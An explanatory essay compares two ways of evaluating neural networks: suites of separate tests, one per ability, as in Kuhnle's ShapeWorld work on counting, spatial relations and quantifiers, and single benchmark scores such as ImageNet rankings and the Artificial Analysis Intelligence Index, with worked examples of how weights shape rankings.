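# Testing neural networks one ability at a time, compared with a single benchmark score

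## Two ways to test a model

Researchers test a neural network by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. They can organise the questions in two ways. A monolithic benchmark is one fixed dataset that mixes many kinds of question and gives each model a single score for comparison. A suite is a collection of small tests, each with its own score, that target individual abilities such as counting objects or telling left from right. In *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) proposed the suite as a way to "unit-test" neural networks, borrowing the term from software engineering, where programmers check the parts of a program one by one.

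### Test sets and accuracy

A test set is a collection of questions, with their answers, that the model did not see during training. Researchers usually gather one large dataset, train the model on most of it and keep the rest for testing. They hold these questions back because a model that had already seen them could score well by memorising the answers. Accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right, so a model that answers 780 out of 1,000 correctly has an accuracy of 78%.

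The same accuracy can mean different things on different questions. Guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions with as many yeses as noes, but only 12.5% on questions that ask which of eight equally common colours an object has.

Much of the early work on separate tests concerned visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released a dataset for the task with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Many of the answers are only a few words long, so a computer can mark them. Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, reproduces a photograph of a cat from this dataset, which comes with the questions "How many cats?" and "What objects is the cat sitting behind?" Both questions count towards the same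 total, although the first requires counting and the second requires recognising objects and understanding "behind".

### Unit tests in software and for models

In software, a unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. Google's guide to software engineering uses the term for tests of narrow scope, such as a test of a single method (a named operation in a program). In one of its examples, the test has a calculator add 2 and 3 and checks that the result is 5. If the check fails, the engineer has a good idea where to look, because the test covers so little. Google recommends a mix of about 80% unit tests and 20% tests with a broader scope.

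A unit test for a neural network is a small test set that checks one well-defined ability in isolation. For example, a counting test might consist of a thousand images, each with a question about how many objects of a certain kind it contains.

The analogy with software is loose. A programmer can run the addition method by itself, but a neural network has no separate counting method, so the tester has to run the whole model on questions where counting is, as far as possible, the only difficulty. It's also unclear how small a unit should be. Kuhnle points out that a tester can narrow a counting test to particular arrangements of objects, or widen it into a test of arithmetic in which counting is only one step.

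The phrase "unit test" has two other meanings in AI research. One is the literal sense used in work on programming, where the tests check code that a model has written. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. HumanEval contains over a thousand unit tests, but it is a monolithic benchmark because its result is one figure for the whole set. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to HumanEval+, an extended version with roughly 764 further tests per problem.

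"Unit test" can also mean an item on a checklist for grading a single response. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, call such items "natural language unit tests". Their scoring model takes a criterion, a prompt and a response, and scores how well the response meets the criterion, with an optional written rationale. *DecIF* (2025) includes typical criteria such as "Is the response under 100 words?" and "Does the response include at least three sources?" A unit test of counting instead pools a model's answers to many questions, so its result describes the model rather than a single response.

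### Counting, spatial relations and quantification

A sub-skill is one ability that a larger task draws on. Three of them will serve as running examples.

The first is counting, as in "How many small spheres are there?" The model has to find the objects that fit the description and count them.

Spatial relations concern where objects are relative to each other, as in "Is the red sphere to the right of the blue square?" Words like "behind" are ambiguous because they depend on where the viewer stands. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, therefore had to define them before they could generate questions with definite answers. They projected the camera's line of sight onto the ground and defined one object as behind another if it lies further along that direction.

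Quantification covers words such as "most", "all" and "no", and fractions such as "a third". An example is "Are most of the squares green?" This looks like counting but takes an extra step. To check the statement "Two squares are red", a model needs only the number of red squares. To check "Half of the squares are red", it must compare that number with the number of squares altogether. In the same way, "most squares are green" is true when

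$$\frac{\text{number of green squares}}{\text{number of squares}} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

If an image has five squares and three are green, the statement is true. Adding two red squares makes it false, because the number of green squares is still three but the total is now seven.

Many questions are composite, meaning that they need several sub-skills at once. For example, a model can get "How many cubes are to the left of the red sphere?" wrong by miscounting or by confusing left with right, and the wrong answer doesn't show which happened.

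### How one score combines several abilities

An aggregate score is one number that averages a model's results over all questions or tests. Suppose for simplicity that every question in a benchmark belongs to exactly one sub-skill. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $n_k$ the number on sub-skill $k$, and $a_k$ the model's accuracy on those. The model gets $n_k a_k$ questions right on sub-skill $k$. Adding these up and dividing by $N$ gives the aggregate score:

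$$A = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

This is a weighted average. The weight $w_k$ is the share of questions on sub-skill $k$, and the weights add up to 1.

A benchmark might have 1,000 questions, of which 600 ask the model to name objects, 200 to count and 200 to judge spatial relations. Model A is very good at naming but poor at the other two tasks, while Model B performs more evenly across all three.

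| | Naming | Counting | Spatial relations | Total, 600/200/200 mix | Total, 400/400/200 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 55% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 75% | 78.0% | 77.0% |

With the original mix, the totals are

$$A: \; 0.6 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 55 = 78.0$$

$$B: \; 0.6 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 75 = 78.0.$$

The models tie, although B is 25 percentage points better at counting and 20 points better at spatial relations. A's lead of 15 points in naming makes up for both, because naming has three times the weight of either.

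Replacing 200 of the naming questions with counting questions puts B eight points ahead, though neither model has changed. The two models tied originally because of the mix of questions. If counting and spatial relations have equal shares, A wins when naming makes up more than 60% of the questions, and B wins when it makes up less. Whoever assembles the benchmark sets that percentage, whether they mean to or not.

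Averaging over tests instead of questions is also a choice of weights, because it counts each of the three sub-skills equally, however many questions each has. With these weights, A gets 66.7% and B gets 76.7%.

The 78% score is still correct as a total. If users ask for naming, counting and spatial judgements in the proportions 600/200/200, and their questions are about as hard as the benchmark's, either model will answer about 78% of them correctly. But the three separate accuracies can't be worked out from the total, because many different sets of accuracies average to 78%.

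An ability profile lists a model's results by sub-skill. Each row of the table, without its totals, is a profile, such as 95%, 50% and 55% for model A. Each entry in this table is a subscore, a score computed only on the questions for one sub-skill. A subscore can come from an existing mixed benchmark if somebody has sorted the questions by sub-skill, whereas a unit test needs questions chosen for one ability from the start. A profile shows how A and B differ, but ranking them requires deciding how much each ability matters.

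### From bAbI to ShapeWorld

The comparison with software testing predates the Cambridge proposal. Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of short questions about short texts, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They were dissatisfied with benchmarks built from science exams and reading-comprehension stories because a single question could require a system to work out what a pronoun refers to, make a deduction and apply common sense, so it was hard to trace a failure to its cause.

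Each bAbI task tests one skill. Weston and colleagues generated the questions and correct answers with a simulator that resembles an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. In one counting example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets some milk and takes an apple. The question is how many objects he is holding, and the answer is two. Another task covers spatial relations with statements about coloured shapes.

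Weston and colleagues wrote that each task should ideally be a "leaf" test case, as independent of the others as possible, and that later tests could combine tasks. Even in this tiny world, the tasks were only approximately independent. They noted that the negation task presupposes the yes/no task, so a system that can't handle yes/no questions will fail both.

In December 2016, Johnson and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook introduced CLEVR, which has a similar aim but uses images. It has 100,000 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and nearly a million automatically generated questions about them. Each question comes with a small program that lists the operations needed to answer it. For "How many red things are there?" the program filters the scene for red objects and then counts them. The researchers could therefore report accuracy by type of question as well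 as overall.

These types are not quite sub-skills, however, because CLEVR classifies a question by the last operation in its program. One sample question asks for the size of the cylinder "left of the brown metal thing that is left of the big sphere". It counts as a question about size, although finding the right cylinder takes two judgements of position. Many CLEVR questions are composite in this way, so CLEVR is a mixed benchmark with unusually good labels. Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on CLEVR was not a goal in itself and that researchers should use it alongside other VQA datasets.

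*ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, April 2017) presented a simulator that draws simple coloured shapes and writes captions for them. The model has to decide whether a caption such as "Most shapes are rectangles" is true of the image. Kuhnle and Copestake described the tasks as unit-testing and named bAbI as the counterpart for text. Their other 2017 paper, presented at a workshop in 2018, proposed "atomic" test datasets for counting, spatial relations and still narrower abilities. They argued that such tests are a better basis for trusting a model than one accuracy number. In an October 2018 talk, *“Unit-testing” deep learning with synthetic data for more informative evaluation*, Kuhnle (2018) presented monolithic benchmarks and tailored unit tests as complementary. He developed the idea in full in his doctoral thesis.

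Researchers still build suites of this kind for much more capable models. *BYO-Eval* (2025) uses artificial images to test counting, identification and localisation separately in models that process both images and text. It measures counting by the average difference between the answer and the true number, and localisation by accuracy. These measures are on different scales, so averaging them into a total would first require deciding how to convert one into the other. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) splits a larger task, counting blocks, into component tests and compares results on the components with results on the full task, for eight models and for people.

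### Three positions

Supporters of separate tests want researchers to build a unit test for each ability that matters and report the results side by side. Others prefer a single benchmark, where everyone uses the same mixed questions and compares models by one score. A compromise is to keep the mixed questions but use a statistical method to infer how strong a model is in each ability from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

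## The case for testing each ability separately

Kuhnle begins his thesis by asking how you would find out whether a system that answers questions about images has learned to count. He expects you would collect pictures of several objects and ask how many there are, making some pictures yourself if you couldn't find enough for every number. You might then add objects that the system should ignore, or check whether it can tell four from five. Researchers on visual question answering instead took photographs from the internet, paid people to write questions about them, and used accuracy on the questions beginning with "How many" as a measure of counting.

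Kuhnle argues that researchers should test counting and similar abilities in isolation, using images and questions designed for the purpose. He gives three reasons. First, checking whether a model has an ability differs from measuring how well it will do in an application. Second, a mixed benchmark is a poor check on abilities because its questions draw on several at once and often contain shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that yield right answers without the ability. Third, these abilities follow rules that people can write down, so a tester can construct questions from the rules instead of gathering examples.

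### Abilities and applications

Kuhnle calls the two jobs capability-focused and application-focused evaluation. Speech recognition is an application. Nobody can write down the rules that turn a sound wave into words, but it's fairly easy to collect recordings with transcripts. Researchers therefore define the task by examples and hold some of them back as a test set. If the recordings resemble the ones users will make, the test accuracy is a fair estimate of how well the product will work. A gain of one percentage point is useful even if nobody knows what caused it.

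A researcher testing for an ability needs to know where a gain in accuracy came from. Suppose a researcher adds a component that should help a model count, and accuracy on a mixed benchmark rises by one point. Kuhnle doubts that a new ability would make so little difference. The model may have become slightly better at recognising objects, or the training run may have been lucky. He cites Reimers and Gurevych, who trained the same language-processing design more than once and compared the resulting models. More than 5% of these comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level.

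The two jobs also need different data. A benchmark has to stay fixed so that researchers can compare this year's models with last year's, while someone examining one ability wants to change the data as soon as a result raises a new question. Overfitting, where a model adapts to the peculiarities of a dataset instead of learning the task, spoils a benchmark, but it doesn't have to spoil a test of one ability. If a model can only master a counting test by counting, then a model that has adapted to the test completely has learned to count.

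Kuhnle thinks visual question answering became a mix of ability test and application. Researchers introduced it to study understanding, then treated it like an application and competed for small gains. He calls the data "semi-artificial" because the questions come from people paid to write them, not from people who wanted to know the answers. A high score on such data doesn't isolate an ability or reliably estimate performance for real users.

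### Mixed questions and shortcuts

The VQA dataset shows how much the mix of questions can affect the total score. According to figures from Kafle and Kanan that Kuhnle reports, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "is" or "are" raises the total by over 5%, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1%. A research group that wants a better total would therefore do better to work on the "is" and "are" questions, even if it finds them less interesting.

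Kuhnle also looked at the total scores of successive models on this dataset, which were close together. Some models had added mechanisms for attending to parts of the image, some had added a memory, and others were assembled from modules to suit the question. Adjusting the details of a simple older design raised its score by about four points, enough to match the first wave of newer models. Kuhnle thinks it unlikely that such different changes all had the same effect on the ability to answer questions, and infers that the benchmark didn't capture the differences between them. It's also possible that none of the changes did much. Total scores are consistent with both explanations, which is a reason to measure more than the total.

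Sorting the benchmark's questions by type would help with this, but a model could still use shortcuts to score well on a single type. Zhang and colleagues, whom Kuhnle cites, found that a model with no access to the images could answer almost half of the VQA questions correctly, including 78% of the yes/no questions. Kuhnle and Copestake explain that people rarely ask about things that aren't in the picture, so the answer to "Do you see a...?" is usually yes. Similarly, "snow" is a good guess when someone asks what covers the ground.

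Kuhnle compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that people in the early twentieth century believed could do arithmetic. Hans was responding to tiny cues the questioner gave unknowingly. Asking him more sums in the same way would only have produced more right answers. The investigators found the cause by changing the conditions and testing other explanations one at a time.

Researchers do repair benchmarks. VQA 2.0, for instance, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which makes it much harder to guess the answer from the question alone. Kuhnle accepts that such repairs address real problems, but he expects each new version to keep some unnoticed flaws. Several of the repairs to VQA are also hard to combine, because each depends on its own careful division into training and test questions. The argument about unnoticed flaws is weaker than Kuhnle's others,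 because designed data can also contain unnoticed cues, as his own did.

### Writing the test from the rules

Counting has rules that don't depend on any dataset. Adding an object that fits the description raises the answer by one, while adding any other object or rearranging the objects leaves it unchanged. Testers can write questions based on each rule, and a program given the contents of the image can work out the answers.

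The rules also imply that a model which can count should handle scenes unlike any it has seen. Kuhnle regards these scenes as the most interesting cases, but standard practice leaves them out because the training and test questions come from the same source.

This argument works best for abilities such as counting, spatial relations, quantification and logical words like "and" and "or". It applies much less to questions that depend on common sense. Kuhnle excludes object recognition, which follows no simple rules even when counting the objects does. He also warns against testing for "multimodal inference" or "intelligent behaviour", since nobody can specify these well enough to say what a good question would look like.

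Kuhnle uses plain coloured shapes so that errors in recognising objects are less likely to be mistaken for failures of the ability being tested. If a model miscounts the dogs in a photograph, it may have missed a dog behind a sofa. A yellow circle on a black background is much harder to miss. Shapes also let the tester create cases that are rare in photographs. Kuhnle and Copestake note that the animals in the VQA images are mostly cats and dogs and the sports are mostly baseball and tennis, whereas a program can draw every shape in every colour as often as the tester likes.

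Success with abstract shapes may not carry over to photographs. Kuhnle gives the example of a system that estimates the size of a crowd, which a test with abstract shapes couldn't evaluate on its own. He therefore presents unit tests as a complement to benchmarks, which would still compare models on a realistic task. Kuhnle and Copestake likewise describe success on artificial data as necessary but not sufficient for genuine language understanding.

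A model can score low on abstract images because its image component wasn't trained on such images, even if it has the ability being tested. When Kuhnle gave one model an image component already trained on photographs, the model's accuracy on simple captions such as "There is a red square" was only 65–70%. It reached 100% with an image component that learned from the shapes themselves.

### A counting test from start to finish

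In the ShapeWorld simulator, a unit test is a complete set of settings that the program uses to generate both training and test examples. In the main experiments, Kuhnle trains each model from scratch for each test. The result therefore shows whether a model of a given design can learn the ability from those examples, not whether an already trained model has it.

The tester begins with a hypothesis, such as "this model can tell exactly how many objects fit a description when other objects are present". Kuhnle's general test of numbers uses the numbers from zero to five with six modifiers: "more than", "at least", "exactly", "not", "at most" and "less than". Some of these captions don't require exact counting. If an image contains nine red shapes, a very rough impression is enough to confirm that at least two are red. Kuhnle therefore made a second version in which every caption says "exactly".

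Next the tester configures the simulator. For number captions, Kuhnle asks for scenes of 5 to 15 objects, with eight possible shapes and seven colours. He also uses a setting that makes a shape or colour more likely each time the program picks it. Without this, most scenes would have only one or two objects of each kind, leaving little to count.

The program then samples a scene by choosing the number of objects and giving each one a random shape, colour, size, position and rotation. If a new object would cover too much of another, the program rejects it. It then produces a list that describes every object and a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, but the model receives only the picture.

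A scene might contain four yellow circles, two green circles, two yellow crosses and a red triangle. A true caption is "Exactly four circles are yellow." The program makes a false caption by changing a true one, usually in a single detail, such as "Exactly three circles are yellow." It can calculate whether each caption is true because the list records every object. It then uses a computer grammar of English to put the caption into words.

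The green circles and yellow crosses are distractors, objects that fit part of the description. They make it possible to catch a model that counts the wrong things:

| Objects the model counts | Number | "At least two circles are yellow" | "Exactly four circles are yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow circles | 4 | true | true |
| All circles | 6 | true | false |
| All yellow shapes | 6 | true | false |
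| All shapes | 9 | true | false |

Both captions are true of the scene. A model that ignores colour, shape or both still gets the "at least" caption right but gets the "exactly" caption wrong. If the scene contained only the four yellow circles, such a model would also count four, so neither caption would distinguish it from a model that uses both colour and shape.

### Removing cues

A model might also do well by learning which captions are plausible, making little use of the picture. This could happen if the program described whatever it had drawn, because small numbers would tend to appear with specific descriptions ("one red square") and large numbers with general ones ("four shapes"). Kuhnle prevents this by having the program choose the number, the modifier and whether the caption will be true before it uses the scene. The program then looks for a shape and a colour that fit those choices.

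The program also discards captions that are true whatever the picture shows, such as "A square is a square", and captions whose truth is debatable. For example, it uses a pair of objects for a caption about left and right only if they are farther apart horizontally than vertically.

To check whether any cues remain, Kuhnle trained one model on the images alone and another on the captions alone. Half of the captions are true, so both models should score about 50% if no cues remain. The image-only model never exceeded 55%, but the caption-only model reached about 60% on most of the tests because of the held-out combinations, another part of the method.

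### Held-out combinations

A held-out combination is a pairing of known concepts that the tester reserves for the test. For example, ShapeWorld draws red circles and blue squares during training, but never a red square. A model that has learned "red" and "square" as separate properties should be able to recognise a red square in the test. If it has memorised each combination of shape and colour as its own category, it will probably fail.

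Kuhnle holds out 13 of the 56 possible combinations in this way. He also reserves scenes with exactly 5, 10 or 15 objects for the test. For the counting example, the tester could train a model on captions about yellow circles and green crosses, then ask it to count the red squares in a scene of ten objects.

Red squares could still appear in the training captions, because the program sometimes produced the words "red square" when it made a true caption false by changing a colour. In training, captions with these words were always false, so the caption-only model learned to reject any caption that named a held-out combination.

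This also makes the results for the full models harder to interpret. They did worse than guessing on captions about held-out combinations, which Kuhnle takes as a sign of overfitting to the combinations in the training data. But the training data also included many captions with the words "red square", all of them false, so the models could have learned to reject such captions. Keeping the held-out combinations out of the training captions as well would have ruled out this explanation. The episode shows that designed data can contain shortcuts. It also shows an advantage of such data, since Kuhnle could trace the cue to a particular step in the program.

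### Running and refining the test

For each test, Kuhnle generates 500,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples, and another 10,000 to check progress during training. He trains each model three times and averages the results. He then breaks the number scores down by number and by modifier, and finds that "exactly" is the hardest modifier for every model. Accuracy on the version with only "exactly" captions is 7 to 10 points lower than on the general test, which confirms the finding.

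A result like this usually leads to a narrower test. Kuhnle's best example of such a refinement concerns "most", which he words as "more than half". A model could judge whether most shapes are red by comparing the amount of red in the picture with the amount of blue, without any sense of number. To find out, he wrote a new generator that draws just two groups of objects and lets him control three things:

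- the ratio between the groups, from an easy 1:2 to a hard 7:8
- the area they cover, by making the objects in the larger group smaller
- the layout, with the groups on opposite sides, in mixed pairs or at random.

If a model relies on area, its accuracy should drop when both groups cover the same area. Changing the layout can also help show which method a model uses. One way to verify "most" is to match each red object with a blue one and see which colour is left over, which should get harder when the groups are far apart. Another is to estimate the number in each group and compare the estimates, which should get harder as the numbers get closer but should not depend on the layout. A tester could also control for area in the counting test, for instance by making four small circles cover as much of the picture as three large ones.

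Programmers often write unit tests before the code, whereas Kuhnle develops his tests as the results come in. He regards a whole series of tests as the argument that a model has an ability. Each test rules out another explanation for the model's earlier successes. The series has no natural end, because someone can always think of another explanation.

### The burden of proof

Kuhnle starts from the null hypothesis that the model lacks the ability, and the experimenter has to show otherwise. He also wants the result to be a clear pass or fail. If a test isolates an ability, he expects a model either to reach 100% or to stay well below it.

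Kuhnle assumes that a model lacks an ability, and he wants more than a statistically significant difference before he gives up that assumption. With enough questions, even a tiny advantage over guessing becomes significant. On 10,000 yes/no questions, for example, a model that guesses every time will score between 49% and 51% in about 95% of cases. A score of 52% is therefore good evidence that the model isn't merely guessing, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model can count.

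He contrasts this with papers that report a gain of a few points, show examples of right and wrong answers, and conclude that the model has learned to reason. By his rule, the wrong answers are evidence against that claim. Someone who can count doesn't usually get "exactly three" right and "exactly four" wrong in equally simple pictures.

### Is the pass mark arbitrary?

Models often score between chance and 100%, which makes it hard to decide whether they pass. Most of the models that Kuhnle compared got 89–90% on the general number test, far above chance. If the pass mark is 100%, one mistake in 10,000 questions is enough to fail. If it is lower, someone has to choose between 99%, 95% and 90%, and nothing in the rules of counting justifies one over another. This problem hardly arises in ordinary software testing, because an addition method that returns even one wrong sum has a bug.

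One reason to test each ability separately is that a perfect score has a clear meaning. On a benchmark of photographs, some questions are ambiguous and some of the recorded answers are wrong, so it's hard to say what a perfect model would score. ShapeWorld calculates its answers from the list of objects, and Kuhnle and Copestake expect people with enough time to score close to 100%. Overlapping objects are an exception because they can hide part of a shape, so Kuhnle recommends turning them off in future tests. Without overlaps, a score of 90% means that the model got one caption in ten wrong because of its own limitations rather than flaws in the test.

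It's also possible to look into a middling score. On a yes/no test, a model that can solve 80% of the questions and guesses the rest will score

$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%.$$

A model that scores 90% might have the ability in some conditions and lack it in others, or it might have a 90% chance of getting any question right. In the first case, the tester can look for the conditions, perhaps large numbers or certain modifiers, and test them separately. In the second, the model is unreliable everywhere. Breaking down the results by type of question can distinguish the two cases, which is more useful than deciding whether 90% is enough.

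But some abilities come in degrees however finely the tester divides them. In Kuhnle's test of "most", with objects placed at random, one model's accuracy fell smoothly from 100% when the groups were in the ratio 1:2 to 85% at 7:8. People who have to judge without counting show the same pattern and are right about 75% of the time at 7:8, but it would be odd to say that they don't understand "most". A curve of accuracy against ratio describes the ability better than a pass or a fail.

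Kuhnle also concedes that, in his experiments, changing a model's settings or the mix of training examples could substantially alter its scores. A model that fails a test might therefore have passed it with different training. He advises readers to use the scores to compare models under the same conditions.

The objection is a good argument against requiring every unit test to end in a pass or a fail. It is a much weaker argument against separate tests, because a tester can report accuracy for each condition without choosing a pass mark. If someone needs a yes or no, the threshold has to come from the intended use. A shop that counts its stock by camera might accept one error in a hundred, while a laboratory that counts doses of a drug would not.

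## The case for one benchmark and one score

Supporters of a single benchmark argue that people choosing between models need a shared set of questions and one score per model. A shop that counts its stock by camera, for example, must choose one system, however many test results it has for each. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which model design to build on. Supporters also argue that a realistic mix of questions gives each ability its proper weight, that a score based on more questions is less noisy, and that any list of separate abilities depends on a theory that may be wrong.

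### Competing on the same questions

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends them in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In the method he describes, researchers train their models however they like and then compete for the best rank on the same held-back questions. He accepts the usual complaints, including that models exploit patterns in the data and that scores distort what models can do. But the method worked for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Research groups competed over accuracy on it for nearly a decade, and models that did better on it also did better elsewhere.

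Hardt calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He points out that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracies don't. If every model's accuracy falls by 12 points on a new set of photographs, the old scores overestimated accuracy on those photographs but still ranked the models correctly.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which 147 are kinds of dog, and people labelled its pictures. ImageNot has 1,000 unrelated categories that don't appear in ImageNet, and a program chose its pictures from the web by their captions. They trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet, although their accuracies ranged from about 40%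 to 60% instead of from 57% to 85%.

The nine designs span years of large improvements, so this is weaker evidence about models that perform similarly. On *BioBench*, a set of ecology tasks with images from drones, microscopes and camera traps, ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in scores among 46 newer models. It also misranked 30% of the models that scored above 75% on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against taking stable rankings as proof that the scores measure capabilities. A ranking can correctly place one model above another without showing that either has a particular ability, such as counting.

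### How one index is computed

Language models can attempt almost any task, so testers now often combine many tests into one figure. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from different developers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, released in November 2026, which combines nine tests in four categories:

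| Category | Tests and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business apps (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode, changes to real software (15%); Terminal-Bench, tasks on a command line (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks on a command line (15%); CritPt, research-level physics (10%) |
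| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, difficult academic questions (10%) |

The company first runs every model on the same tasks under the same conditions. It repeats some tests and averages the results. For example, it repeats the physics problems five times.

It then puts the results on a common scale. Most tests already give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The company converts the rating with

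$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%.

The last step is the weighted average. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is

$$0.25 \times (40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) = 26.05,$$

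which matches the official total of 26.0 apart from rounding.

The weights determine how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. A model can raise its total by one point by solving four more of the 40 physics problems or by gaining 20 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA. The factual accuracy test has the same weight as the physics test but 3,000 questions, so one physics problem is worth 0.25 points, as much as 75 factual accuracy questions.

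The formula that converts Elo ratings also acts as a less visible weight. It divides by 2,000, so a rise of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points to the total. If it divided by 1,000, the same rise would add three points, although the table would still list AA-Briefcase's weight as 15%.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

Although a benchmark should stay fixed, the Intelligence Index changes often. Its four categories had equal weights in January 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the category for agents, now called knowledge work, to 34% and cut the general category to 18%. In September it gave those two 30% each and the others 20% each, and in October it went back to equal weights. With the June weights, Mistral Large 4's four category scores would give a total of 27.2, and with the September weights 28.1. (The tests within the categories changed as well, so these totals only illustrate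 the effect of the weights.)

In a September 2026 announcement, which the newsletter The Code archived, the company wrote that the changes bring the index closer to real work, add private questions that are harder to game, and reduce saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. But scores from before and after a change of tests can't be compared directly. When version 4.0 came out, the top score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, the news site The Decoder reported in January 2026.

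One solution is to link old and new tests through the models that took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their work, at the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assigns each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

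$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

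On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Researchers can therefore compare the two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Nobody sets the weights by hand here, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Adding ten coding benchmarks would pull the capability number towards coding. Ho and colleagues write that they chose a single number for simplicity and that it can't fully capture what models can do. For example, in their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

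### Matching the questions to real use

If a benchmark's questions are a fair sample of what users ask, its total score estimates how often the model will succeed for them. Such a sample weights each ability by how often users need it, and tests abilities in the combinations that occur in use. Separate tests of each ability don't provide this estimate by themselves.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* applies this idea to particular professions. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the real tasks of a field, using a classification of work activities modelled on O*NET, a US database of occupations. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the legal index and 35% of the strategy and operations index, so a gain of 20 points on that test would add one point to a model's legal score and seven to its strategy and operations score.

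This is a sensible use of the argument, but it leads to a separate score for each kind of user. The general index gives a quarter of the weight each to office projects, coding, science and factual questions, and few people divide their work that evenly. The argument also holds only if the questions resemble real use, and the VQA questions, which paid workers wrote, did not.

Even if a benchmark includes each task exactly as often as it comes up in real work, it may give the tasks the wrong weights. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that benchmarks use a convenient weighting instead of one that reflects economic or ethical importance, because the gains and losses in real work are unevenly spread. A lawyer may ask a model to summarise documents a hundred times for every time she asks it for a precedent, but one invented precedent in a court filing could do her more harm than a hundred clumsy summaries.

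### How much rankings depend on tasks and weights

Hardt doesn't extend his claim about stable rankings to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often each one beats the others.

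Ranking by wins has a surprising weakness. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank three models, here called P, Q and R, and then a fourth model, S, joins them:

| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q tie with 10 wins each. Adding S puts Q ahead, 19 wins to 16, because S loses to Q on all nine tasks but to P on only six. Yet adding S does not change the order of P and Q on any task.

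This follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Applied to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, it rules out any method of combining rankings that always meets three conditions:

- no single task decides the result
- a model that is ahead on every task is ahead overall
- the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

Averaging scores avoids the problem with S, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. The ranking then depends on the size of each lead, and therefore on how the tasks are weighted. Zhang and Hardt measured this by replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks every model's lead on that task by the same proportion, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then used a program to search for the combination of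 changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

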